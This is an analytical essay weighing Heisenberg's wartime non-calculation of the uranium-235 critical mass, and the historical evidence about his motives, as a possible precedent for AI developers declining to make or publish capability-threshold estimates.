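# Deliberate non-computation as a safeguard: Heisenberg's critical mass and AI capability thresholds

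## Critical mass, capability thresholds and the ways of keeping a number from use

Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, led the theoretical side of Germany's research on nuclear fission during the Second World War. The German army wanted to know whether uranium could yield a bomb. Whether such a bomb was worth building depended heavily on how much uranium it would take. Heisenberg had the skill to calculate this amount but apparently did not. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945) Myths and Facts*, writes that he "refrained from calculating" a precise value, and reports an analysis concluding that Heisenberg's papers from 1939 and 1940 stop one step short of the figure, a step he was able to take. Gottstein worked for twenty years at the institute Heisenberg directed after the war, and writes partly in his defence.

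In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk published a bestseller that credited the German physicists with keeping the bomb from Hitler on moral grounds, and historians and physicists have argued about their motives ever since. The dispute is relevant to companies that build advanced AI systems, which now estimate when their models will become capable of serious harm. If leaving the critical mass uncalculated once helped to keep a weapon from Hitler, a company might wonder whether to avoid making such an estimate, or at least avoid publishing it.

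### Why kilograms or tons mattered

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface, and the reaction dies out. In a larger lump, more of them hit another nucleus before they can escape. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions.

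For a government deciding whether to pay for a bomb, the rough size of the critical mass mattered far more than its exact value. The figure was for uranium 235, a rare form that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Rudolf Peierls, a former student of Heisenberg's who worked on the British bomb project, explained in The New York Review of Books in 1993 that before the war physicists had separated isotopes (the lighter and heavier forms of an element) only for light elements, and only in milligrams. Producing kilograms for a bomb would require scaling up the process a million times. Most scientists who might have considered a bomb would have guessed that it needed tons, a further factor of a thousand, and so they did not take the idea seriously. Anyone who did think it through could see that kilograms would be enough. Separating that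 much would take, in Peierls's words, "a tremendous effort, but not a prohibitively difficult or expensive one".

In Britain, an inaccurate estimate of the critical mass was good enough for officials to act on. In the spring of 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees from Nazism, wrote a short memorandum for the British authorities that put the critical mass in the range of kilograms. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, note that the work apparently took a few days and that the figure was seriously too low. The physics was still essentially right. In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and worth pursuing, and the American crash programme followed a little later.

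Germany never had a document like it, and Popp and colleagues regard that lack as the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme. Among the rival explanations in the American Institute of Physics' *Fission Research (1939-1945)* is one that gives the calculation less weight. On that view, the correct calculation was far from obvious and would have changed little, because producing even a few kilograms of fissile material required a huge long-term project that German scientists could scarcely imagine proposing in the middle of a war. Even with the correct figure, the programme might have failed for lack of funding.

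Germany's uranium project, whose scientists are often called the Uranium Club, began in April 1939 under Abraham Esau of the Reich Research Council. Army Ordnance took it over when war broke out that September, had the physicist Kurt Diebner administer it, and handed it back to the Council in 1942. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), counts Heisenberg and the physical chemist Paul Harteck among the project's most important scientists. Heisenberg worked on the theory of fission and reactors, and Harteck worked on enriching uranium and producing heavy water. At its largest, in 1942, the project employed about seventy scientists. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for its whole wartime budget, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. When American troops reached Heisenberg's laboratory in April 1945, they found a small test reactor that had never sustained a chain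 reaction.

### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says its models need stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds because they cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, and find out only after training it. Deciding beforehand which abilities would be alarming, and how to respond, makes it harder to justify dropping the safeguards once a product is ready to ship. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, call such thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release.

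The thresholds appear in safety frameworks, published policies in which developers tie them to safeguards. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading companies promised to publish one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had issued the first version of its own in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in that version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions changed a good deal. Frameworks of this type have since become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

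One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research itself. The company will consider it met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change. The worry is that progress this fast could quickly bring on every other danger the policy lists. The measures tied to this threshold include central logs of all critical development work, ambitious security projects and risk reports that outside experts review.

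Developers run capability evaluations to test what a model can do in areas where its abilities could cause serious harm. The results depend partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability, since a model may fail a test that it would have passed with better instructions or tools. Developers use the results and the general trend in capabilities to form a threshold estimate, a judgement of where a threshold lies, how close a model is to it, or when a model will cross it.

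These are separate judgements, and they can differ. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later the company told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two statements and concludes that both can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

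A critical mass is a fact of nature, so two competent groups who assume the same conditions should arrive at the same value. A capability threshold is less fixed, because a company sets it in its own policy and can change it. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April 2026, after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean more than one thing.

### Four ways to keep a number from use

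This section distinguishes between the author, the patron, rivals and the public. The author is whoever could produce the number. The patron pays for the work and decides what to do with it. Heisenberg's patron was Army Ordnance and later the armaments ministry, while in the case of AI the patron is a company's leadership and investors.

Non-computation means not working out a quantity one could work out, so that nobody in the organisation knows it. The author, the patron and the public all lack the figure, and so do rivals unless they do the work themselves. No spy can steal it and no superior can demand to see it, but the author also cannot use it to warn anyone or to notice that a general belief is wrong. The term covers an omission from any cause, which matters because the absence of a calculation does not show why nobody did it. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, argues that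 Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945 and takes this as a sign that he had not been working on a bomb. If so, the missing figure can be explained without supposing that he refused to calculate it.

Withholding means knowing a result but not publishing it, though the author may still share it with a patron. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, kept their results from the world but reported them to their government. Thomas Powers claimed in *Heisenberg's War* that Heisenberg deliberately kept what he knew from the German authorities and from his own colleagues. Peierls examined the claim in his review and found it "without substance".

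The usual reason for withholding is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. One kind, the attention hazard, requires no technical detail. It draws attention to a possibility people had overlooked, so merely announcing that something is feasible, or nearly so, may do the harm.

Tiered disclosure gives trusted experts and governments more detail than it gives the public and rivals. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages redacted, and commits to identifying the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and sharing that analysis with policymakers. Because tiered disclosure is designed to keep the patron and the state informed, it is a poor model for what anyone believes Heisenberg did.

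Giving a false figure is the only one of the four ways that requires a lie. It leaves the recipient worse off than having no figure, because people stop asking a question they think is settled. Gottstein reports a possible example, a hypothesis from the cryptologist Carl Meyer about Farm Hall, the English country house where British officers held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. On first hearing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg said there that a bomb would take two tons of uranium 235. Meyer suggested that Heisenberg knew better and gave an outdated figure to hide what he knew, because a British officer was within earshot and he hoped to bargain with his knowledge. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had forgotten the older, smaller estimates. Even if Meyer was right, Heisenberg was deceiving his captors three months after Hitler's death, and the lie had nothing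 to do with keeping a bomb from Germany.

An honest mistake belongs in none of these categories, though an outsider could confuse it with any of them. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose held that Heisenberg did calculate the critical mass during the war and wrongly arrived at tons, a view he restated in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999). If Rose was right, Heisenberg made the error in good faith and passed it on to his patron. Contemporaries also had trouble telling the cases apart. In a March 1944 letter that Popp and colleagues quote, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that a newly published German paper on uranium might show "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance".

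### The argument in steps

The case for treating Heisenberg's missing number as a model for AI developers rests on four premises.

1. The omission was chosen. Heisenberg could have worked out the critical mass and decided not to.
2. The omission slowed the programme. With the figure in hand, Germany would have gone further towards a bomb, or gone sooner.
3. Others could not soon supply the number to the people who would have used it.
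4. The AI case is alike in these respects. A developer can choose not to make a threshold estimate, its absence would hold back something dangerous, and nobody else would soon fill the gap.

The argument concludes from these premises that developers should not calculate, or should not publish, estimates of when their models become dangerous. That conclusion also requires a judgement that the benefits of this restraint outweigh its drawbacks.

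The first two premises are independent. An accidental gap could have slowed the German work as much as a deliberate one, and a deliberate gap could have made no difference if Germany was unable to pay for a bomb anyway. The case's value as a precedent depends mostly on effects, so the second and third premises matter more than the long quarrel over Heisenberg's conscience would suggest. Motive still matters somewhat, because a company that takes the question very seriously and is considering whether to leave it unanswered can learn little from a group that lacks a number because it never took the question seriously.

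By the spring of 1940, two physicists in Birmingham, working in secret for the other side, already had a rough figure. The third premise can therefore only mean that nobody would have given the number to the German authorities in time. Independent reproduction, which means reaching the same result without access to the original work, could make the premise false. In AI, many groups could do this. Rival companies test their own models, and outsiders can test any open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

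The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which may be weakest because the two numbers have different uses. A ministry would have learned from a critical mass in kilograms that a bomb was within reach, but the bomb itself would not exist until somebody built it. A threshold estimate usually concerns a model that already exists or is in development. Not making the estimate leaves the model's abilities unchanged, and under a framework like Anthropic's it also removes the finding that triggers the safeguards. Publishing the estimate, however, could help a rival government or a would-be attacker learn which abilities are close enough to be worth pursuing. The argument for withholding an estimate may therefore succeed even though the argument for never making one fails.

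## What Heisenberg calculated and what he left undone

The surviving papers partly support the first premise's assumption that a calculation is missing. They contain no wartime calculation of the critical mass by Heisenberg, but one includes a rough figure that may be his, and several people remembered him naming others. Some of these figures are in kilograms and some are in tons.

### The report of 1939 and 1940

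The physicists whom Army Ordnance had gathered for the uranium project held their second meeting on 26 September 1939. Heisenberg left with the task of setting out the basic theory of how to use nuclear energy. His report on "the possibility of the technical acquisition of energy from uranium fission" came in two parts, dated 6 December 1939 and 29 February 1940. The first contains the theory, and the second contains more specific calculations and an evaluation of measurements. The report remained secret until 1971.

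Heisenberg's report is about reactors. He worked out when a chain reaction in a sphere of uranium would keep itself going, and concluded that ordinary uranium would work if combined with heavy water or very pure carbon. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) counts only two of the report's 41 pages that mention explosives. On those pages, Heisenberg wrote that enriching uranium 235 was the only way to make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than any in existence, and that the material would have to be almost pure. He did not estimate how much of it a bomb would need.

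This passage is too short to settle how much Heisenberg understood when he wrote it, and readers disagree. A bomb depends on fast neutrons, while a reactor of the kind he was planning runs on neutrons slowed by another material. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, think Heisenberg was right to ask for nearly pure uranium 235 but gave a mistaken reason, because he had not yet recognised the role of fast neutrons. Meyer and Schwarz draw the opposite conclusion from the same sentence, because they think anyone who insisted on nearly pure material must already have had fast neutrons in mind. Heisenberg said in 1945 that he had always known about them, but, as Popp and colleagues point out, he did not say since when.

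Peierls published a theory of the critical mass in the autumn of 1939 but, like Heisenberg, put no numbers into his formulae at the time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. He and Frisch did so a few months later. Heisenberg is not known to have done so until August 1945.

### The figures people attributed to him

The table lists the figures in the order Heisenberg is supposed to have given them. It places Hahn's undated recollection with the wartime figures.

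| Date | Figure | Recipient | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | "A few kilograms" | Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with his own laboratory | Ardenne's memoirs |
| During the war, date unknown | 50 kilograms | Otto Hahn, the chemist who co-discovered fission | Hahn's own words at Farm Hall, 6 August 1945 |
| February 1942 | 10 to 100 kilograms | Army Ordnance | An unsigned report of that month |
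| June 1942 | "About the size of a pineapple" | Field Marshal Erhard Milch | An interview with Heisenberg in the 1960s |
| 6 August 1945, at dinner | 10 tons, or perhaps 2 | Fellow prisoners | Farm Hall transcript |
| 6 August 1945, late evening | "About a ton" | Hahn | Farm Hall transcript |

Ardenne recalled asking both Heisenberg and Hahn how many grams of pure uranium 235 would set off an explosive chain reaction. He wrote that both answered "a few kilograms". His memoirs place the conversations in 1940, but the chronology in the same book dates Heisenberg's visit to 28 November 1941 and Hahn's to 12 December. Meyer and Schwarz treat the earlier year as a printing error. In 1989 Ardenne confirmed the story to the writer Thomas Powers and showed him a guest book with both signatures. The signatures show that the two men came to the laboratory, but Ardenne's memory is the only evidence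 for what they said there. Hahn's answer adds little support, since he was a chemist and may well have got his figure from Heisenberg.

Of these figures, only the estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms appears in a wartime document, a 144-page review of the whole project that Army Ordnance produced in February 1942. The review's unnamed author qualified the estimate with "presumably". Meyer and Schwarz follow an earlier book by the historian Mark Walker in holding that Heisenberg must have been responsible for the estimate, whoever wrote the words. They call it conclusive evidence that he knew during the war that the critical mass was a matter of kilograms. That claim is too strong, because the attribution to Heisenberg is an inference. Popp and de Klerk think that Kurt Diebner, the project's administrator, most probably wrote the report's introduction.

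The review also gives no sign of a calculation behind the number. Its technical part draws on 135 secret reports, yet Popp and de Klerk found that the brief chapter on a uranium explosive cites none of them. The tenfold range could be a guess, or it could come from a real calculation with poor data, since nobody in Germany had enough uranium 235 or plutonium to measure their properties well. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who edited the Farm Hall transcripts, told Meyer and Schwarz in 2009 that somebody in the Uranium Club seemed to have done the calculation, but he did not say that it was Heisenberg.

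Heisenberg lectured to senior research officials in the same month. The text, translated in Heisenberg and Cassidy's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995), shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain fissile material. This does not show that he knew how much of it a bomb needs, so the lecture is no substitute for the missing calculation.

The pineapple is the best known of the figures and one of the weakest. On 4 June 1942, at a meeting in Berlin with the armaments minister Albert Speer, Milch is supposed to have asked how large a bomb it would take to destroy a city such as London, and Heisenberg to have compared it to a pineapple. Meyer and Schwarz accept only one original written record of the exchange, the transcript of an interview the writer David Irving held with Heisenberg in the 1960s. Powers cites a 1948 letter in which Heisenberg told the story. One other person who remembered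 the occasion confirmed the pineapple, while the physicist Erich Bagge remembered a football. The accounts agree that Heisenberg described something small enough to hold, but a comparison of size does not give a mass, and he may have meant only the uranium inside the bomb.

Hahn's figure of 50 kilograms is stronger evidence, because he brought it up in front of Heisenberg, in a conversation the British were recording, and Heisenberg did not deny having given it. But Hahn did not say when he had heard it or how Heisenberg had arrived at it.

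If all four wartime reports are accurate, Heisenberg was thinking in kilograms by about 1942, but the reported figures range from a few kilograms to a hundred.

### The Farm Hall recordings

Much of the dispute depends on what Heisenberg said during his six months at Farm Hall, which began in July 1945. British staff recorded the prisoners' conversations on shellac discs. They transcribed the parts they considered important, mostly about what the Germans knew of bomb building, and only summarised other discussions. They then resurfaced and reused the discs. As Bernstein and Cassidy explain in *Bomb Apologetics*, Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, compiled the English versions into reports every week or two. The first copy went to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

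The full transcripts became public in 1992. The two known copies, in the British and American national archives, differ slightly. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) notes the loss of the speakers' voices and tone, the conversations that nobody wrote down, and the German wording of all but a few passages. Heisenberg's lecture of 14 August survives in German, but historians have only an English translation of most of what he said on 6 August.

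These losses affect the figures. In the transcript Heisenberg doubts that the Americans could have "10 tons" of pure uranium 235, and moments later Hahn asks why he now says that one needs two tons. Meyer and Schwarz conclude that "ten" should read "two", because Hahn heard "two". They may be right, but Heisenberg may also have named two tons in a remark that the staff left out, and nobody can check without the discs.

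### From 6 August to 14 August 1945

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others. Heisenberg did not believe it. He suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities, and said he could not imagine that the Americans had tons of pure uranium 235. Hahn replied that he had thought one needed very little, and asked whether 30 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg said it would not. When Hahn reminded him of the 50 kilograms, Heisenberg said he would rather not commit himself for the moment, because it depended on whether the bomb had taken "50, 500 or 5000 kilograms, and we don't know the order of magnitude".

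The nine o'clock news confirmed that the bomb was real. Later that evening Heisenberg and Hahn talked alone. Heisenberg guessed at a method that might have given the Americans 30 kilograms of uranium 235 a year, and Hahn asked whether they would need as much as that. Heisenberg thought they certainly would, but added, "quite honestly I have never worked it out". He explained that he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure material. Hahn then asked how the bomb exploded, and Heisenberg improvised an estimate of about a ton. This was more than thirty times the 30 kilograms he had treated as a plausible requirement earlier in the conversation, but he apparently did not remark on the difference.

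Bernstein and Cassidy credit Heisenberg with clearly understanding how a bomb differs from a reactor, but they judge that his improvised estimate has nothing to do with how a bomb works and that he did not seem to know how to define the critical mass. Walker is more lenient, attributing much of the confusion that night to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone, more than to a lack of understanding. This explanation fits the disbelief at dinner better than the talk with Hahn, when Heisenberg had accepted the news and was calmly explaining the physics.

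Eight days later he gave his colleagues a lecture on the bomb, this time with a proper theory. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, finds that he made the same calculation that the physicist Robert Serber had presented at Los Alamos in 1943, in lectures that became a training manual for the bomb project. Heisenberg's numerical results were close to Serber's, although he knew one important property of uranium 235 only within wide limits. Walker calls the result better than the first attempt but still not accurate. Both descriptions can be true, since a sound method will not give a precise answer when the data are poor.

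The contrast between the two dates is the best evidence about what Heisenberg had done during the war. Popp and de Klerk take his failure on 6 August as proof that he had never made the calculation before. Bernstein and Cassidy say more cautiously that they see no convincing evidence of an earlier one. The cautious version is safer, because people forget their own work. Still, it is hard to believe that a theorist of his ability had once worked through the problem carefully and then gave the wrong kind of argument when a colleague asked him about it directly.

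The lecture also shows that Heisenberg was capable of solving the problem. Unlike in 1940, he had the advantage of knowing that a bomb had worked. But the calculation took him about a week, in captivity, with no laboratory and few new facts beyond those in the newspapers and on the radio.

### Explaining the tons

Rose thought Heisenberg gave a figure in tons on 6 August because he had believed it since 1940. In his 1998 book, which Meyer and Schwarz quote at length, Rose argued that Heisenberg misunderstood critical mass, confusing the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction with the much larger amount he thought necessary for a large explosion. According to Rose, Heisenberg was "content to let his thinking rest on this shaky basis" for the rest of the war. In 2005 The New York Times gave the general public a version of this account, reporting that Heisenberg had apparently made a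 mistake in 1939 and arrived at a number that was far too high.

The estimate in tons is on record only from August 1945, so Rose needed evidence linking it to the early years of the war. He relied on a ratio in Heisenberg's 1939 report between the neutrons escaping from a uranium sphere and the neutrons coming from a source. Meyer and Schwarz object that Rose took the second number to mean neutrons that the uranium itself produced, whereas Heisenberg meant neutrons from a separate source at the centre of the sphere. Readers can check this against Heisenberg's definition in the report. The correction removes Rose's main documentary support for the early date. The wartime figures in kilograms also weaken his case.

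Rose's other evidence is stronger. In May 1940 Paul Müller, a young theorist in Berlin, wrote a paper on the conditions for using uranium as an explosive. He described an unstable reactor, which Rose took as a sign of how backward German thinking about bombs still was. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Müller's ideas were not Heisenberg's, and that Heisenberg let younger colleagues pursue their own ideas. Popp and colleagues do not share Rose's view that Heisenberg had calculated the critical mass, but they agree with Rose on this point. They describe the passage on explosives in Heisenberg's own report as a vague account of an exploding reactor. One can therefore reject Rose's claim about a wartime calculation in tons and still doubt that Heisenberg had a clear idea of a bomb in 1940.

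In Meyer and Schwarz's "bargaining chip" account, Heisenberg hid what he knew from British listeners so that he could trade on it later. This account depends on his believing that Germany was ahead in nuclear research. He had some reason to believe this, because in May 1945 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, an old friend who was interrogating him for the Americans, had told him that physicists in the United States had had more important things to do during the war. Meyer and Schwarz also cite as support his remark on 7 August that there was "a possibility of making money" if the Americans had not got as far with their reactor as the Germans had.

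Heisenberg did not seem to think anyone was listening, which is one difficulty for Meyer and Schwarz's argument. A month earlier, Diebner had wondered aloud whether there were hidden microphones, and Heisenberg had laughed and said that the British did not know "the real Gestapo methods". His wife later wrote that he had meant this as a joke at the expense of any listeners, which would support their argument, but she was relying on what he told her after his release. The physicist Charles Frank, who introduced a published edition of the transcripts, concluded that the prisoners made no effort to feed information to the Allies.

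The late conversation with Hahn is harder to explain as deception. By then Heisenberg knew that the Americans had built a bomb, so a false figure could no longer hide much about how to make one. Meyer and Schwarz therefore explain this second mention of tons as a simplified picture for a chemist who did not know the theory. They argue that Heisenberg must have seen how badly the result clashed with the existence of a working bomb. They must therefore assume that he was deceiving his listeners at dinner and simplifying for Hahn a few hours later, and they must also explain why he told Hahn that he had never worked the figure out. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he had a deeper understanding and chose to keep it from Hahn.

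Gottstein's suggestion that Heisenberg had once made a rough estimate of the critical mass and forgotten it requires far fewer assumptions. Meyer thought it impossible that a physicist could forget even the order of magnitude of such a fundamental quantity. That would be a good objection if Heisenberg had calculated it, but a rough guess from three or four years earlier is much easier to forget, particularly for someone who had since been working on reactors and cosmic rays.

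### What the reactor theory already contained

The claim that Heisenberg could have produced the figure in 1940 rests on the mathematics of his report. He had studied a uranium sphere in a steady state, in which the number of neutrons stays constant, because that is how a reactor runs. He did not treat the case of a bomb, in which the number grows extremely fast. Meyer and Schwarz show that he could have made at least a crude estimate for a bomb from his reactor theory, because the condition that marks the critical size is the same in both cases. The fuller treatment required only standard mathematics, which he had learned as a student in Munich. They add that there is no hard evidence that he did either. They also quote Bernstein, who found it "remarkable" in *Heisenberg and the critical mass* (2002) that Heisenberg did not take the next step.

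McCauley agrees about the mathematics but is less sure that Heisenberg saw what it meant. The critical size in the 1939 theory does not depend on the neutron source at the centre of the reactor, so the same result applies to a bomb, which has no such source. Heisenberg did not emphasise this point and, in McCauley's reading, misinterpreted it. At Farm Hall he recalled the theory and applied it to a bomb, using a formula identical to the one from 1939.

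McCauley's account makes the gap easier to understand than the alternatives do. If Heisenberg had the right formula all along but had not grasped how far it applied, both his poor answer in 1945 and his quick recovery make sense. Rose has to explain how a man who had the concept wrong for five years could correct himself in about a week, while Meyer and Schwarz have to explain why a man who could see the answer in 1940 answered so badly in 1945. McCauley's account also implies that Heisenberg's ability to calculate the critical mass is better established for August 1945 than for the spring of 1940, where the case rests only on the judgement that a physicist of his quality should have seen the step.

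*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least seven attempts to work out a critical size for reactors or bombs. Two are Heisenberg's, one for a reactor in 1939 and one for a bomb in August 1945. He "apparently did not make a bomb calculation" in between.

The word "apparently" is necessary because the files may be incomplete, which makes a missing document weak evidence. Still, American investigators collected some 400 secret reports from the project, and a careful calculation this important would probably have left some trace in them. Heisenberg told Rittner in June 1945 that the captured documents did not give a true picture of how far the German experiments had advanced. But he was speaking of experiments rather than calculations, and he had a reason to make the work sound impressive because he was asking for talks with Allied scientists.

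People attributed rough and inconsistent figures to Heisenberg, but no careful wartime calculation by him is known. From February 1942, however, German Army Ordnance had an estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms in its own report, whoever supplied it. "Non-computation" therefore accurately describes only the lack of a careful calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls gave the British government together with their argument that a bomb was feasible.

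## Whether the omission was a choice

Heisenberg's omission of the critical mass calculation was deliberate only if he saw that the critical mass mattered, could have calculated it, and chose not to because of what the answer would lead to. Writers on the subject give four main explanations for the omission, and only one of them, that he refused to do the calculation, meets all three conditions.

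| Explanation | He saw that the figure mattered | He could have obtained it | He held back because of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of interest | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Relief at not having to choose | Perhaps | Perhaps | No, he was glad the decision never came |
| Error | No, he misunderstood the problem or thought he had the answer | Not until he corrected the error | No |

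Relief is a feeling about how things turned out, so it cannot by itself explain why he calculated nothing.

Heisenberg's ability to calculate the critical mass is the least disputed of the three conditions. He did it in about a week in August 1945, and even Popp and colleagues, who think poorly of the German work on bombs, call the German physicists more than capable of it. It is less certain that he saw in 1940 how his reactor theory applied to a bomb.

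### Whether the figure mattered to him

The answer depends partly on what the army had asked Heisenberg to do. Gottstein writes that Army Ordnance wanted him to find out whether a nuclear bomb was possible, which would make the critical mass central to his assignment and its absence in need of explanation. Popp and colleagues say that his task was to devise a heat engine (a reactor), and are not surprised that he never tried to calculate a critical mass. His report was almost entirely about reactors, which favours their view, but it also mentioned explosives, so he cannot have thought that bombs lay outside his subject. His instructions would explain only why nobody made him do the calculation, not why he didn't do it unasked, as Frisch and Peierls did. Popp and colleagues are themselves puzzled that no physicist in Germany took up a problem that should have fascinated them.

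On the evening of Hiroshima, Heisenberg told Hahn that he had never worked out the critical mass because he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium 235. This is a practical reason, but a slightly circular one, because whether separating uranium 235 is hopeless depends on whether a bomb needs kilograms or tons, which he would have learned from the calculation. His reason also applies only to uranium 235. By 1941 the German physicists knew that a reactor would produce another explosive, later called plutonium, which chemists could extract without separating isotopes.

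Some wartime evidence does suggest that Heisenberg thought a bomb was remote. Gottstein reports that Heisenberg, in an October 1941 letter to a friend, called the use of atomic energy for large-scale destruction "imagination run wild", though he did not rule it out for the distant future. He wrote this before anyone needed an excuse for failure, which makes it better evidence than most of what he said after 1945. But he was working on a military secret and had good reason to play it down. If he meant it, he may not have seen that the critical mass figure could change his mind.

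Samuel Goudsmit thought Heisenberg had failed to understand the problem. Goudsmit was the scientific head of Alsos, the American mission that tracked down the German physicists, and in his 1947 book *Alsos* he claimed that they had pictured a bomb as a reactor running out of control. Walker's *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) traces part of this belief to a second-hand report that Hahn's institute had estimated a bomb would weigh at least eight tons. Walker thinks the informant had confused a bomb with a reactor. Goudsmit was not a neutral judge, since his parents had died at Auschwitz and he wanted to persuade Americans that government control ruins science. According to the London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg*, he later conceded some of his mistakes and eventually wrote to Heisenberg to apologise.

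If Goudsmit was right, or if Rose was right that Heisenberg had calculated a figure in tons, then Heisenberg was not refusing to do a calculation, because he did not know there was one left to do. The same would be true of 1940 if he had no clear idea of a bomb yet.

### Claims that he held back on purpose

Muggenthaler (2002), in *Total formal*, quotes Robert Jungk's claim that the German nuclear physicists had followed "the voice of their conscience". Heisenberg and his colleagues had told Jungk how content they were that a bomb was so difficult to build. According to Gottstein, Jungk presented this contentment as a secret plan to keep the bomb from Hitler. Jungk came to regret his book, and Physics Today reports that late in life he called it an "example of the temptation of wishful thinking in history".

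Heisenberg objected to Jungk's book as soon as he had read it, according to *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*. In November 1956 he asked Jungk not to think he was claiming any part in the resistance. He had "always felt very ashamed before the people of July 20th", the conspirators who tried to kill Hitler in 1944, some of whom were his friends. Jungk printed extracts from Heisenberg's correspondence in the 1957 Danish edition but, as Gottstein points out, omitted this remark.

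Thomas Powers revived the argument in 1993, writing of Heisenberg and the bomb programme, "He killed it," a line Time quoted in its review. According to Michael Frayn in The New York Review of Books, the physicist and historian Gerald Holton took Powers's thesis to be that Heisenberg had calculated the critical mass correctly and hidden it by "cooking up" a false result. Frayn's play *Copenhagen* owed much to Powers's book. If the thesis is true, Heisenberg is an example of withholding or falsifying a result rather than of non-computation, and anyone imitating him would have to do the calculation first.

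The evidence for concealment is poor. Heisenberg told high-ranking officials during the war that nuclear explosives were possible, which he would have been unlikely to do if he hoped they would lose interest. Powers's best argument, made in an exchange with Frayn, is that the dispute is really about an anomaly, the absence of a German bomb when American intelligence officers went looking for one. But the cost of the work and the army's priorities could account for that absence even if Heisenberg concealed nothing.

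Image Journal (2017) gives a milder version, based on published letters and a later article by Powers. In this account, a group of the physicists agreed not to deny that a bomb was possible, but to stress that Germany could not build one in a realistic time. Image Journal calls this a way of saying no without using the word. But the physicists seem to have believed what they agreed to say, so they needed no moral motive to say it. The agreement was also about what to tell the authorities, so it doesn't explain why the critical mass was not calculated. Heisenberg told even his wife that the physicists "had been spared the difficult moral decision".

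Kurt Diebner told a more specific story to the physicist Friedwardt Winterberg, who worked for him in the 1950s and recounted it in *More on How Nazi Germany Failed to Develop the Atomic Bomb* (Physics Today, 1996). In this account, Diebner planned to inform the War Ministry after a successful reactor experiment that the project could now produce material for a bomb. A senior colleague, perhaps the physicist Walther Gerlach, warned him that "everyone will be against you", and he never wrote the letter. Winterberg takes this as evidence of a silent conspiracy. However, the story is second-hand and was published some forty years after Diebner told it. The colleague may also have been thinking of the danger of promising the regime a weapon that the physicists could not deliver.

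Heisenberg did obstruct the project at least once. Popp and colleagues report that, with help from Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger physicist and one of his closest friends, he blocked a plan to move a particle accelerator called a cyclotron from Copenhagen to Germany. Physicists there could have used it to make and study tiny samples of plutonium. The cyclotron belonged to the institute of Niels Bohr, Heisenberg's old mentor, so loyalty to Bohr would explain this at least as well as opposition to a bomb.

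### Not wanting to know

Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, inferred from Farm Hall that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war. The inference is reasonable, since anyone designing a bomb would have needed to know the critical mass. But it does not explain why Heisenberg had not worked on one. He would have been just as ignorant of the critical mass if he had refused to work on a bomb, had no interest in bombs, or only ever had orders to build a reactor.

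The Russian physicist Evgenii Feinberg reported that Bethe thought Heisenberg perhaps did not want to know the critical mass. Gottstein repeats this, but then drops the "perhaps" and treats it as Bethe's conclusion. Even without the hedge, "did not want to know" could mean that Heisenberg dreaded what he would have to do with the answer, or that he did not care about the question. Gottstein next writes that Heisenberg was interested in reactors and not in weapons, which suggests the second meaning.

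Gottstein's statement that Heisenberg "refrained" from the calculation also sounds as if it describes a decision. Yet Gottstein denies that moral scruples, sabotage or incompetence explain the outcome. In *Heisenberg's Message to Bohr* (2001), he wrote that the moral question "simply did not arise, because a bomb did not seem feasible", and that Heisenberg was relieved not to have to choose between obeying an order to build the bomb and risking his life by refusing. On this account, "refrained" can mean little more than that Heisenberg did not do the calculation.

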